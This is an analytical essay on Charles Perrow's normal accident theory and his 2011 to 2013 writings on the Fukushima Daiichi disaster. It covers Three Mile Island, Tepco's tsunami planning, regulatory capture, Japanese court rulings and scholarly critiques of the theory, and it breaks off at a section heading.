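# Charles Perrow on Fukushima and nuclear denial, 2011–2013

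## Perrow's accident theory and what happened at Fukushima

Charles Perrow (1925–2019) was an American sociologist who studied organizations, for most of his career at Stony Brook and Yale. He is best known for his theory of normal accidents, according to which some technologies will eventually have a serious accident no matter how well people run them. Nuclear power was his main example from the start. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. Perrow was 86, and over the next two and a half years he wrote a series of short pieces about why the accident happened, whether such plants should exist at all, and how officials talk about radiation.

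Perrow came to the subject in 1979, when he wrote a background paper for the President's Commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he recalled that he had until then explained organizations mostly by who held power in them, but that this accident seemed to involve something else. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) extended the idea to chemical plants, aircraft and ships. *The Next Catastrophe* (2007; paperback with a new preface, 2011) examined how modern societies concentrate people, hazardous materials and economic power in places where a single disaster can hit them all. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2010) lists a 1980 study of safety goals for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American regulator, and later testimony for opponents of the Shoreham and Seabrook nuclear plants.

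Perrow had foreseen this particular danger, though he was never an engineer and was not a neutral observer in 2011. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he called it easy to imagine an earthquake or a storm knocking out a plant's main power and its backup together. *The Fukushima Accident* (Ladkin 2011), a safety specialist's analysis from Bielefeld University, quotes Perrow's remark in *The Next Catastrophe* that no storm or flood had "as yet" knocked out both a plant's outside power and its backup generators. Four years after that book was published, Fukushima Daiichi lost both when an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded the generators.

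### How a normal accident comes about

Perrow's theory starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. *Accidents, Normal*, his 2001 encyclopedia article, lists six sources of failure: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment. Engineers know this, so they add spare pumps, buffers and alarms, which are nearly always enough to contain a single failure. Perrow was interested in the rare cases when two or more failures, perhaps quite small ones, interact in a way that no designer foresaw and no training covered.

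Whether that can happen depends on what Perrow called interactive complexity, meaning that parts of the system can affect one another in unplanned ways that are hard to see. This complexity increases when equipment sits close together, when one component serves several others, and when operators know the state of the process only through instruments. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage is an example. Perrow called systems with little of this complexity linear, such as an assembly line, where a breakdown in the middle affects machines near the end in predictable ways.

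Tight coupling is a separate property. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads quickly from one part to the next because the process cannot be delayed, the steps come in a fixed order and there is little slack. The only buffers and substitutes are those the designers thought to include, whereas people can improvise in a loosely coupled system.

Perrow needed both complexity and tight coupling in his theory because a system can have one without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so when part of it gives way, people understand what is happening but can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its parts often interact in unexpected ways, but a colleague can still take over a missing teacher's class. Perrow placed nuclear plants high on both scales. Their complexity lets failures combine unnoticed, and their tight coupling spreads the effects before anyone has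 worked out what is happening. Operators then tend to assume that they face a more familiar problem and act accordingly.

Perrow called an accident "normal" when its possibility comes with the system, even if it rarely happens. An Ohio University course review of *Normal Accidents* quotes his explanation: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." A normal accident need not be large, either. Perrow used a separate term, catastrophic potential, for how many people an accident could kill or harm, and most of the normal accidents he collected were not catastrophes. The combination of interactive complexity, tight coupling and catastrophic potential led him to argue for abandoning some technologies, scaling them back sharply, or redesigning them from the ground up.

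Perrow argued that better management could not easily prevent such accidents, because tight coupling and complexity require opposite kinds of control. Events in a tightly coupled system move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole, so control has to be centralized. But when a complex system develops an odd combination of small faults, the operators on the spot need to make the decisions because only they can make sense of it. Perrow doubted that any organization could do both at once.

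IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) summarizes Perrow's view that engineers who add redundancy after a failure also add interactive complexity, and so make a normal accident more likely. A spare pump, for example, brings its own valves, wiring, sensors and maintenance schedule, each of which can fail or mislead someone. This argument describes a tendency and does not show that every backup does more harm than good. Perrow himself wrote in 1981 that backup systems help to prevent accidents.

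### Three Mile Island

The accident that gave Perrow the theory began on 28 March 1979 in the plant's Unit 2. In a reactor of this type, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core and passes it to a second loop of water, which boils and drives the turbine. The trouble started with a small leak in the equipment that cleans the water in the second loop. Four failures then combined:

1. The main pumps in the second loop stopped, so the turbine shut down and the core lost its normal way of shedding heat.
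2. Emergency pumps started, but they pushed against two valves that workers had left closed after maintenance. A repair tag hid one of the indicator lights that would have shown this.
3. Pressure rose in the core's own loop and a relief valve opened, as it should have. Then it stuck open, and cooling water began to drain away.
4. A light on the control panel indicated that the relief valve had closed. It registered only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close.

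All of this took about thirteen seconds, according to the Ohio University review. The operators now had contradictory readings, with pressure falling in the core but rising in the pressurizer, a tank that cushions the loop against shocks. They had learned never to let that tank fill completely with water, and no instrument showed the water level in the core. So they cut back the emergency injection of water, the only thing keeping the core covered. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out about a third of the coolant. More than half the core melted, and Perrow credited a newcomer to the control room, about two hours in, with the insight that saved the rest.

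By Perrow's count, three of the four failures had happened before, and operators could easily have handled any of the four on its own. The other was the failure of a newly installed safety device, almost certainly the indicator light that the plant had added after the same valve failed once before. The light was meant to reveal a stuck valve, but it hid one instead. After the accident, the reactor's builder, Babcock & Wilcox, told operators to keep the emergency injection running in such cases. Within months, Perrow reported, that instruction proved dangerous at another plant, and the experts moved back towards the old one.

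Three Mile Island is an imperfect example of the theory, though, because there had been warnings. The same type of valve had already failed at least eleven times at other plants. In September 1977, it stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the water, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. The Davis-Besse reactor was at about nine percent of capacity and was not damaged. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox spent months trying to get a warning out to other plants, but the company sent it only after the Three Mile Island accident. Perrow replied that warnings stand out only afterwards. Utilities were sending the regulator some 2,000 event reports a year, and nobody could have told in advance which mattered.

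That is a fair point about the memos, but it is less convincing for the three auxiliary pumps, which by Perrow's own account the plant had put out of service two weeks earlier in breach of federal rules. By 2001 he conceded that people at all levels of the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He still claimed that an accident would have happened eventually even if they had. That may be true, but one accident at a badly run plant cannot establish that a better-run plant would also have had one.

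### Accidents that are not normal

Perrow considered component failure accidents far more common in industry than normal accidents. In a component failure accident, one part breaks and the damage follows a path that anyone who knows the system could have predicted. A collapsing dam can kill thousands this way. Better parts, inspection or training can prevent such accidents.

Perrow also ruled out accidents caused by bad management. His test was whether people were seriously trying to be safe. In a textbook normal accident, nobody did anything badly wrong or cut corners to keep production up. He therefore excluded the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in the Soviet Union, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, because in each case designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. In December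 2012 he put Fukushima in the same category.

The distinction between the two is not always clear in practice. A company that skimps on maintenance has more small failures, and so more chances for two of them to interact. The choice of label also has financial consequences. As Perrow pointed out in 1981, owners prefer to call an accident unique, a freak of nature for which nobody is liable. Failing that, they call it a one-off fault that they have since fixed. His example of the "unique" accident was a building that collapses in a giant earthquake.

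### Fukushima Daiichi, March 2011

Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, had six boiling water reactors, in which the core turns water directly into the steam that drives the turbine. When a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck offshore on 11 March 2011, units 1, 2 and 3 were running. Workers had moved all of unit 4's fuel from its reactor to a storage pool higher in the building, and units 5 and 6 were already shut down and cool. Control rods slid into the three running cores and stopped the chain reaction within seconds.

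Radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and Ladkin stresses that operators must actively cool the core for years. Cooling needs electricity. The earthquake had damaged the power lines to the site, as NucNet's *IAEA Fukushima Report* (2015) notes, so the plant's diesel generators started up. Up to this point, the safety systems had worked as planned.

The tsunami arrived about three quarters of an hour after the earthquake. Perrow's figures for it need some care, because he was writing within weeks. Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima, risk, and probability*, gave a maximum expected wave of 10.5 feet, a plant on a 13-foot cliff and an actual wave of 30 to 46 feet, and further down he mentioned a requirement to withstand 19 feet. The two design figures, 10.5 and 19 feet, belong to different years. Omoto (2016), in *Learnings from Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident*, reports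 that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco), which owned the plant, put the hazard at 3 metres in 1966 and at 5.7 metres after a review in 2002. The 13-foot cliff is a mistake, since official investigations put the ground around units 1 to 4 at about 10 metres above sea level. They put the height of the flood at 14 to 15 metres, so the water stood several metres deep around the reactor buildings and reached roughly two and a half times the height that Tepco had most recently planned for.

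The seawater ran into the basements that housed backup generators. It also wrecked electrical wiring, which made outside power hard to use even after crews had run a new line to the site. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one event disables several safety devices that the designers had counted as independent. With no grid, turbines or generators, the operators had only batteries, which last a few hours at most. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report, found that planners had assumed no plant would lose all electrical power for more than a short time, and had not considered that several reactors on one site might get into trouble together.

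Without cooling, the water around the fuel boiled away and the cores of units 1, 2 and 3 melted. The hot zirconium tubes that hold the fuel reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, which exploded in the buildings of units 1 and 3, and then in unit 4, where the reactor was empty. The gas had reached unit 4 through ventilation pipes shared with unit 3. Crews pumped seawater into the reactors, though salt corrodes the piping, and later used truck-mounted concrete pumps to pour about 100 tonnes of water a day into unit 4's fuel pool. Ladkin thinks these improvised measures prevented a much worse catastrophe.

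More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, and in 2015 many still could not go back. Japan first rated the events at the damaged reactors at level 5 on the international nuclear accident scale, then in April 2011 gave units 1 to 3 a single level 7 rating, the highest. Its regulator estimated at the time that the plant had released about a tenth as much radioactivity as Chernobyl, and officials later doubled that estimate.

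Perrow (2013), in *Fukushima Forever*, wrongly stated in passing that the meltdown began with the earthquake, well before the tsunami. Ladkin mentions some evidence that the shaking damaged critical systems, but that damage does not mean the core was melting, and the generators supplied power until the water came in.

### Perrow's writings on the accident

- 16 March 2011: *Charles Perrow on the Fukushima Daiichi reactors*, a letter to colleagues that faults the siting, layout and design, and supposes, wrongly, that the plant had escaped three meltdowns.
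- 1 April 2011: *Fukushima, risk, and probability*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, an expanded version of the letter that asks planners to prepare for the worst case as well as the likely one.
- 1 November 2011: *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, also in the *Bulletin*, on why some systems are too dangerous to exist even with good regulation.
- December 2012: *Getting to Catastrophe*, in the *Montréal Review*, a look back over his books in which he says that Fukushima was not a normal accident.
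- September 2013: *Nuclear denial*, in the *Bulletin*, a history of how governments, industry and some scientists have played down radiation harm since 1945.
- September 2013: *Fukushima Forever*, in the *Huffington Post*, a popular version of that history with a warning about the fuel pool at unit 4.

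## Why Perrow thought the accident happened

Perrow thought the Fukushima accident had familiar causes. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* essay *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011), he called the disaster commonplace, even "prosaic", and exceptional mainly in its size. In the abstract, he listed failings that he saw in many recent disasters: failed regulation, ignored warnings, inept disaster response and ordinary human error. His April essay had also faulted the way the industry thinks about risk. He published both essays before any of the major Japanese inquiries had finished, so their findings are a fair test of his account.

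### Planning by precedent

Tsuneo Futami, a nuclear engineer who ran Fukushima Daiichi in the late 1990s, said that "the thought of a tsunami never crossed my mind" while he was in charge. He said that engineers can work only from precedent, and that there was none. Perrow saw this as a classic example of what goes wrong when planners prepare only for events they consider likely.

Perrow took his alternative, possibilistic thinking, from Lee Clarke, a Rutgers University sociologist who coined the term and wrote *Worst Cases* (2005). Clarke argued that planners should also ask what the worst possible event would do, however unlikely it seems. At Fukushima Daiichi, planners who asked this would soon have seen that any wave high enough to cross the site would reach the backup generators in the basements. Perrow thought that flood protection for the generators and their fuel would have been cheap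 for a plant that had long since paid off its construction costs, but he gave no estimate.

In his March letter, Perrow wanted the industry to embrace "all imaginable risks", but almost anything is possible, and no budget could cover preparing for all of it. He did not explain how planners should choose among these risks without estimating probabilities. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that planners should not wait for everyone to agree on the odds if a failure would be catastrophic and the protection is cheap.

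Perrow also conceded more than he needed to when he wrote that the chance of serious tsunami damage at the plant had been "extremely small". An analysis by the American think tank Carnegie Endowment (2012) found that Tepco and its regulator had paid too little attention to evidence that large tsunamis flooded the region about once every thousand years. If each of those waves would have swamped the plant, the chance of at least one in 40 years of operation was 1 − 0.999^40, or about 4 percent, and over 60 years it was nearly 6 percent. Those chances are high for an event that could melt several reactors, so a careful probabilistic assessment would also have given reason for alarm.

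An argument that Perrow credited to his colleague John Downer, then at Stanford, partly explains why the risk seemed so much smaller. The world has few reactors, of many different designs, so their operating record is too short to demonstrate the very high reliability they need. The record of tsunamis at nuclear plants is even more limited. A site with a 7 percent chance of a serious flood each year would still have about a one in twenty chance of going forty years without one. Perrow called such records "statistically meaningless", which goes slightly too far. Forty years without a serious flood does rule out very frequent floods, though it cannot distinguish a flood expected once in a thousand years from one expected once in a million.

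Tepco came close to agreeing with this diagnosis. In October 2012, a task force led by the company's president published a plan for reforming its nuclear division. In that plan, TEPCO (2012) described how each department had relied on the one before it:

- The tsunami assessors took the 3.1-metre wave from the 1960 Chile earthquake as the historical high, and so believed that their own figure of 5.7 metres was about twice as cautious as it needed to be.
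- The equipment managers designed for 5.7 metres without checking how cautious it was.
- The safety managers did not fully apply defence in depth, the practice of assuming that each layer of protection will fail and adding another behind it, to outside events such as floods.
- The risk management committee discussed tsunamis only as a threat to the plant's licence.

Tepco had also concluded that no massive tsunami would come because it had found no watermarks or records of one. But the written records went back only a few centuries, and the geological analysis only about a thousand years. There was also more precedent than Futami thought. Perrow pointed to a 30-foot tsunami on Japan's west coast in 1993, and Tepco admitted that it had made no use of the lessons from a 1999 flood that cut outside power at Le Blayais, a French nuclear plant.

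Perrow's mistaken "13-foot cliff" makes the planners look more reckless than they were. A plant at that height would have flooded in the 19-foot wave that Tepco planned for. The ground was actually about 10 metres high, more than 4 metres above the planned wave, which helps to explain why people felt safe. According to the task force, the tsunami assessors did not realize that a wave higher than the site would lead directly to a severe accident.

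He also wrote that the Onagawa nuclear plant was "a few miles" from Fukushima Daiichi, but it is more than 110 kilometres up the coast. Onagawa was closer to the epicentre, and the tsunami reached about 13 metres there. But its builders had put the plant almost 15 metres above the sea, and its reactors shut down safely.

### Six reactors and one flood

Tepco planned to add two more reactors to the six at Fukushima Daiichi. Perrow argued that putting so many on one site exposed all of them to a common-mode failure such as a power loss.

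Suppose a plant has two backup generators, and each fails 1 in 100 times the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, both generators fail together 1 time in 10,000. If a flood also disables both 1 in 1,000 of those times, the chance of losing both rises to 0.001 + (0.999 × 0.0001), or about 0.0011, which is about 11 times as high.

| Invented arrangement | Chance of losing every generator |
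| --- | --- |
| Two generators, no flood risk | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two generators, both exposed to the flood | about 1 in 910 |
| Three generators, all exposed to the flood | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Two generators, one out of the flood's reach | about 1 in 9,100 |

Adding a third generator to the same basement barely helps, because nearly all of the risk now comes from the flood. Moving one of the original two uphill removes most of that risk. Similarly, an air-cooled generator at unit 6 of Fukushima Daiichi survived the flood and powered units 5 and 6, neither of which melted down.

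Perrow also worried that radiation from one damaged reactor at the site could keep workers away from the others. The task force confirmed that management had never told plant staff to prepare for trouble at several units at once, and that the long emergency exhausted the workers.

Perrow proposed spreading reactors across more sites, which he said would carry a small economic penalty. He gave no costs to support this. More sites along the same coast would mean fewer reactors in any one flood, but also more places for a flood to hit. Neighbouring reactors can also help each other. By 2002 Tepco had connected the power supplies of different units so that one could feed another, but this was little use to units 1 to 4 when the water disabled all their generators together.

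### Regulators and the industry

Perrow's political explanation centered on regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Japan had two nuclear safety bodies in 2011. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency inspected and licensed plants, but it was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission advised the government and wrote guidelines. Perrow reported that the word "tsunami" did not appear in the guidelines until 2006, and that even then they only recommended that utilities take the danger into account.

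He saw the same pattern in the United States. The Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated the industry until the government created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to separate the two jobs. In his March letter, Perrow complained that the new body drew its commissioners from people with industry connections and served as a stepping stone to lucrative industry jobs. His best example is the Mark 1, the type of reactor containment used at Fukushima Daiichi. Critics warned in the 1970s that it was too weak. A senior American regulator agreed that it was the more dangerous design but thought that a ban "could well be the end of nuclear power", since so many utilities had already accepted it. General Electric, which designed the containment, disputes the criticism, and Perrow admitted that nobody yet knew whether the weakness had mattered in Japan. He also accused the Nuclear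 Regulatory Commission of securing a jail sentence for the person who had done most to prevent a meltdown at the Davis-Besse plant, but he gave no name or source.

The Japanese inquiries supported Perrow on the main point. In July 2012, the investigation commission of the Diet, Japan's parliament, called the accident man-made. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco, and described the regulators as captives of the industry. An independent commission organized by a private think tank, the Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation, blamed a "twisted myth" of absolute safety. According to PreventionWeb's *'Fukushima tragedy could have been avoided'*, which relayed an account from the *Bulletin*, that belief left the government and Tepco unprepared "on almost every level". Kingston's *Mismanaging Risk and the Fukushima Nuclear Crisis* quotes Haruki Madarame, the chairman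 of the Nuclear Safety Commission, telling the Diet in February 2012 that, while safety standards improved elsewhere, "we wasted our time coming up with excuses" for not meeting them.

Perrow's explanation is less convincing. He wrote that Japan and the United States have weak central governments, which makes dangerous industries hard to regulate. But he also quoted a Kobe University seismologist who said that nuclear power was "national policy" and that people were reluctant to scrutinize it. That describes a government strongly committed to the industry. Japanese critics speak of a "nuclear village" of utilities, manufacturers, officials and academics who shared a commitment to building plants.

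Perrow was right about the complacency, but he was probably also wrong to attribute one damning quotation to the Nuclear Safety Commission rather than the World Nuclear Association, the industry's international trade body. In April he cited the commission as concluding that, if a tsunami struck a plant, "No radiological hazard would be likely." In his March letter, the link beside those words leads to a page of the association.

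The American regulator, which Perrow considered captured by the industry, was stricter than its Japanese counterparts in one respect. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it made plants prepare for the loss of large areas to fire or explosion. TEPCO listed its failure to learn from those measures among the reasons it was unprepared.

Japan moved nuclear safety from the economy ministry to a new authority in September 2012, but this has not ended the kind of scandal Perrow described. He noted the "ritual resignations" of Tepco's chairman in 2002 and its president in 2007, after revelations of falsified data and unreported accidents. Hindustan Times' *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign* (2026) reports that two top executives of a Japanese nuclear operator resigned in September 2026 amid a scandal over tampered earthquake data, as Japan was reviving nuclear power.

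### The warnings

Perrow had defended the people who missed the warnings before Three Mile Island, but in 2011 he was much harder on Tepco. His April list of ignored warnings included:

- criticism of unsafe Japanese practices from the American regulator and international agencies in 1990;
- a warning from a Japanese engineering group in 2002;
- a member of parliament who raised the plant's 19-foot tsunami standard with Tepco at least 20 times in 2003;
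- the Kobe seismologist, who resigned from a nuclear safety board in 2006 because it neglected earthquakes and tsunamis;
- an engineer who admitted falsifying documents about a flawed vessel in reactor 4.

These vary a great deal in value. The politician's complaint was specific and correct. The vessel in reactor 4 is evidence about honesty in the industry, but it did not cause the meltdowns, since that reactor held no fuel on 11 March. The 1990 criticism, as Perrow describes it, was about unsafe practices in general. He did not name the engineering group, but if he meant the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, its 2002 work was hardly a clear warning. Tepco used the society's method to get its reassuring figure of 5.7 metres, and in 2012 Tepco's task force blamed the company for relying too heavily on that method.

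Perrow's list omitted the most important warning. In 2002 a government body published a long-term earthquake assessment that implied a large tsunami could start off Fukushima. In 2008 a trial calculation for Tepco, based on that assessment, gave a wave of 15.7 metres at the plant. Perrow's old defence, that a warning is hard to pick out among thousands of others, doesn't work here, because this result concerned Tepco's own plant and the height was well above the ground the reactors stood on.

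Tepco's explanation for its inaction supports Perrow's view that commercial pressure worked against safety. The task force wrote that people had feared an immediate shutdown if the tsunami studies became public. They also worried that new protection against severe accidents would alarm local residents, strengthen the anti-nuclear movement and help people who sued the company. Tepco added no more such protection after 2002. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Tokyo Electric Power didn't act on safety issues before tsunami* (2012) reports that Tepco was acknowledging for the first time that it could have avoided the crisis. The admission is more credible because Tepco made it while its former executives faced a huge lawsuit, although the company also had a reason to appear contrite, since it wanted to show that its other big plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, was in safer hands.

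### Whether anyone could have foreseen the tsunami

Japanese courts have been much more lenient with Tepco's managers than the inquiries were. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court did order four former executives to pay the company 13.321 trillion yen in a shareholder lawsuit, according to CNIC's *News Watch*, a bulletin from a Japanese anti-nuclear group. The judges considered the 2002 assessment reliable enough to oblige managers to act. The Tokyo High Court overturned that ruling in June 2025. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the presiding judge thought Tepco should have respected the assessment but did not consider it a sufficient basis for rushing into construction work. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) also reports the court's finding that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of that size.

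In the criminal case, the Tokyo District Court acquitted three former executives of negligence in 2019. A higher court upheld the verdict even though, as The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs over Fukushima* notes, it conflicted with the shareholders' victory. In March 2025 the Supreme Court finalized the acquittals of the two surviving defendants. According to Newsday, the court ruled that the 2002 assessment was not considered reliable and that Tepco's officials could not have predicted such a wave from it.

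Victims have also failed to make the state pay. In June 2022, the Supreme Court found the government not liable in four group lawsuits, and lower courts have followed it since. Xinhua's *Japanese court orders Tepco to compensate Fukushima evacuees* (2026) reports the most recent case, in which 221 evacuees sought 2.9 billion yen. On 2 September 2026, the Osaka District Court awarded some of them about 90 million yen from Tepco, but nothing from the state, because it thought stricter regulation would probably not have prevented the accident.

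These rulings weaken the claim that Tepco's managers plainly knew the wave was coming, but they weaken Perrow's argument much less. This is because the courts had to decide whether the evidence was strong enough to hold individuals or the state legally responsible, while Perrow asked whether a dangerous plant should have had protection against a flood that its owners thought unlikely.

The difference is clearest in the 2022 decision on the state's liability. The majority reasoned that regulators would have required a seawall, and that a wall based on the 2008 calculation would not have stopped the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from a different direction. But watertight rooms and a generator on higher ground do not depend on predicting the wave's direction. Tepco's task force concluded that the company could have taken the necessary measures even with its earlier tsunami estimates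 if it had applied defence in depth.

### The response

Tepco's findings also fit Perrow's charge that the response was inept. The task force said training had been treated as a formality. Staff could not quickly connect temporary batteries and compressors themselves, supplies ran short, and important facts about the equipment got lost among trivial ones. Orders from Tepco's headquarters and the prime minister's office added to the confusion.

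The government also handled the evacuation badly. It widened the evacuation zone from 3 to 10 and then 20 kilometres in less than a day, so some people had to move repeatedly. It began publishing its computer forecasts of where the radiation might spread only on 23 March, after some residents of the town of Namie had fled into the path of the plume. But moving people quickly was also dangerous. The criminal case against the executives concerned 44 elderly patients who died after their health worsened during or after evacuation from a hospital and a nursing home.

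On the evening of 12 March 2011, Prime Minister Naoto Kan and his advisers discussed whether pumping seawater into unit 1 might restart the chain reaction. Ichiro Takekuro, a Tepco executive at the prime minister's office and later one of the defendants in the criminal case, then telephoned the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, and told him to stop pumping until Kan approved. Yoshida quietly told his staff to ignore the order before he announced it, and the pumping continued. In May 2011, politicians and newspapers in Japan wrongly claimed that Kan had ordered the plant to stop, and the story became well known.

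## Whether nuclear accidents are inevitable

Tepco's own task force concluded that the company could have prevented the meltdowns. If so, Fukushima is odd evidence that nuclear accidents are inevitable. Perrow was inconsistent about whether Fukushima showed this. In the abstract of his November 2011 essay, he wrote that normal accidents "will inevitably occur" in complex, tightly coupled systems, and gave Fukushima as an example of the cascading disasters that result. But in the body, he called the failures on his list "independent of normal accident theory". That April, he had used Three Mile Island as his example of a normal accident.

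Perrow concluded in December 2012 that neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima was a normal accident. He argued that management failures caused both, and that complexity and coupling contributed to the Fukushima disaster but did not cause it.

This classification is better because anyone who knew the plant's layout could have predicted the course of the damage once a flood disabled the generators in the basement. The explosion at unit 4, fueled by hydrogen from unit 3, comes closer to a normal accident, but it happened four days after the plant lost power.

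Some commentators still call Fukushima a normal accident, although Perrow decided it was not one. In *Fukushima: a "normal accident"*, Morris calls nuclear plants excellent examples of systems in which accidents are inevitable. The mistake is easy to make because Perrow did think nuclear plants were prone to normal accidents, and his own abstract encouraged that reading. *Fukushima Nuclear Catastrophe 3.11*, by Atsuji, Cook and colleagues, is closer to his final view. It describes an organizational disaster caused by avoidable human errors.

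### Ordinary failure and normal accidents

Perrow had two arguments for getting rid of nuclear plants, and he often made them without separating them. One was that ordinary failures by companies, regulators and emergency planners are inevitable, partly because safety costs money. In April 2011, he complained that American managers have to maximize quarterly profits, which leads to riskier designs, less vigilant maintenance and lobbying against costly rules. He thought state ownership in Sweden and France seemed to work better but guaranteed nothing.

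The other argument is the theory of normal accidents, which applies even to an organization that avoids all these faults. Perrow concluded that either way, nobody can make such a system completely safe, so it should not exist if it could kill enough people.

Fukushima supports the argument from ordinary failure. It provides almost no evidence about how often a well-run plant would melt down, because Fukushima Daiichi was not well run. An obvious reply to Perrow is therefore that plants need better managers. To answer it, he has to show that bad management is normal.

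John Downer, the colleague whose point about short operating records Perrow had borrowed, made much of that case for him. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013) argues that risk assessments usually assume that people will follow the rules, within certain bounds. Downer finds it hard to think of any institution in history where everyone followed every rule all the time. An assessment that leaves out rule-breaking is therefore wrong in the same way as one that underestimates earthquakes. Even operators who followed every rule would sometimes have to improvise, because no set of rules covers every situation.

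This argument convincingly shows that every plant will have lapses, but not that the lapses will be bad enough to melt a core. The Onagawa plant belonged to the same national industry, had the same regulators and was hit by the same tsunami, but its reactors shut down safely.

Perrow allowed an exception for systems that engineers can divide into modules, an idea he took from the social scientist Herbert Simon. A failure in one module stays there, and engineers can test each module separately. Perrow illustrated this with the nineteenth-century textile industry. New England had giant integrated mills, which were efficient but vulnerable to fires, floods and downturns. Philadelphia had many small firms, and when one failed, its workers moved to another nearby.

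In the 2012 essay, Perrow wrote that existing nuclear plants could not be modularized or decentralized and so "simply should be abandoned". He had been milder in April 2011, when he wrote that since the plants exist, the least people can do is try much harder to prevent failures. The 2012 essay gives no engineering argument for abandoning the plants, but the Ohio University review of *Normal Accidents* gives one, which is that every fission reactor needs prompt and lasting cooling after a shutdown, whatever its layout. According to the review, Perrow did think that designers could improve somewhat on American reactors, which were essentially enlarged submarine reactors.

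### Whether anything could refute the theory

Perrow acknowledged that an inquiry can always find someone at fault. This is awkward for a theory about accidents in which nobody did anything badly wrong. If every inquiry finds someone at fault, there may be no accidents that fit the theory, or only those in which Perrow was willing to excuse the people responsible.

Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that the perspective does not appear to be falsifiable, for two other reasons. A long record without a normal accident does not rule out a future one, and whether an accident counts as normal depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. They would still teach the theory because, they argue, even if it is a truism, society does not behave as if it were true.

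Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argues in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?* (2001) that the theory's main example was not a normal accident. He argues that management failures readily explain it, especially failures to pass on information. He suspects that Perrow wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and points out that blaming management does this equally well. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he adds that the theory covers very few accidents and that its concepts are ill-defined.

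Downer's paper cites the sociologist Brian Wynne, whose argument partly answers Hopkins. Wynne held that the Three Mile Island operators responded rationally to ambiguous rules and information. He wrote that claiming more competent operators would have avoided the emergency assumes that someone could have complete knowledge of the reactor. This defends the operators, but Hopkins was blaming their managers. Sending the warning about the Davis-Besse plant would probably have prevented the accident, and the failure to send it is just the kind of communication failure Hopkins had in mind.

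The theory does have a testable version. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) quotes at length a footnote in which Perrow admitted that his ratings might be circular. He may have judged how complex and tightly coupled a system was partly from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. He wrote that a proper test would need more rigorous concepts and systems that his book had not covered. If researchers rated designs in advance and the complex, tightly coupled ones had no more system accidents than the rest, that would be evidence against the theory.

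### Safer organizations and safer designs

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues think that Perrow's ratings do not match the accident record. He rated nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. He rated mining fairly low, but it has always been dangerous.

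This comparison weakens Perrow's argument less than it appears to, because he said that most industrial accidents are component failures, and a count of all accidents does not measure the kind he was writing about. Leveson and colleagues also cite refineries and chemical plants as dangerous examples of manufacturing, which Perrow rated as low risk. But he classed petrochemical plants separately, as complex and tightly coupled, so their bad record supports his argument.

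The critics' objection to how Perrow grouped systems is stronger. He rated whole industries, though complexity and coupling are properties of particular designs. For instance, he classed space missions as tightly coupled, but spacecraft designers prefer conservative, loosely coupled designs. Nuclear plants do not all have to share the same properties either. The critics suggest that Perrow generalized from the United States, where one basic reactor design dominated.

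Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also deny that safety measures always add complexity, though they agree with Perrow about redundancy. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and the core partly melted. But engineers can also substitute safer materials, simplify a design or separate its parts, and they don't have to foresee every way a ship might sink to provide lifeboats. Dulac and colleagues therefore call Perrow's advice not to build such systems overly pessimistic.

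That is a good answer to the claim that safety efforts are self-defeating, but it does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The critics themselves say that designers choose complex, tightly coupled systems because such systems are often more efficient, which gives a utility under commercial pressure a reason to choose them again.

Researchers around Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts were more optimistic about organizations. They studied aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and other hazardous operations with good safety records, and called them high-reliability organizations. These organizations prioritized safety, paid close attention to small problems, and let people with the relevant knowledge make decisions in a crisis.

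Dulac and colleagues reply that these cases tend to support Perrow. Controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors with limited contact between them, so there is time to correct a mistake in one place. The carriers were training in peacetime and could delay or divert flights in bad weather. The systems were loosely coupled, and safety was nearly their main purpose, whereas a power company also has to sell electricity.

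### How often

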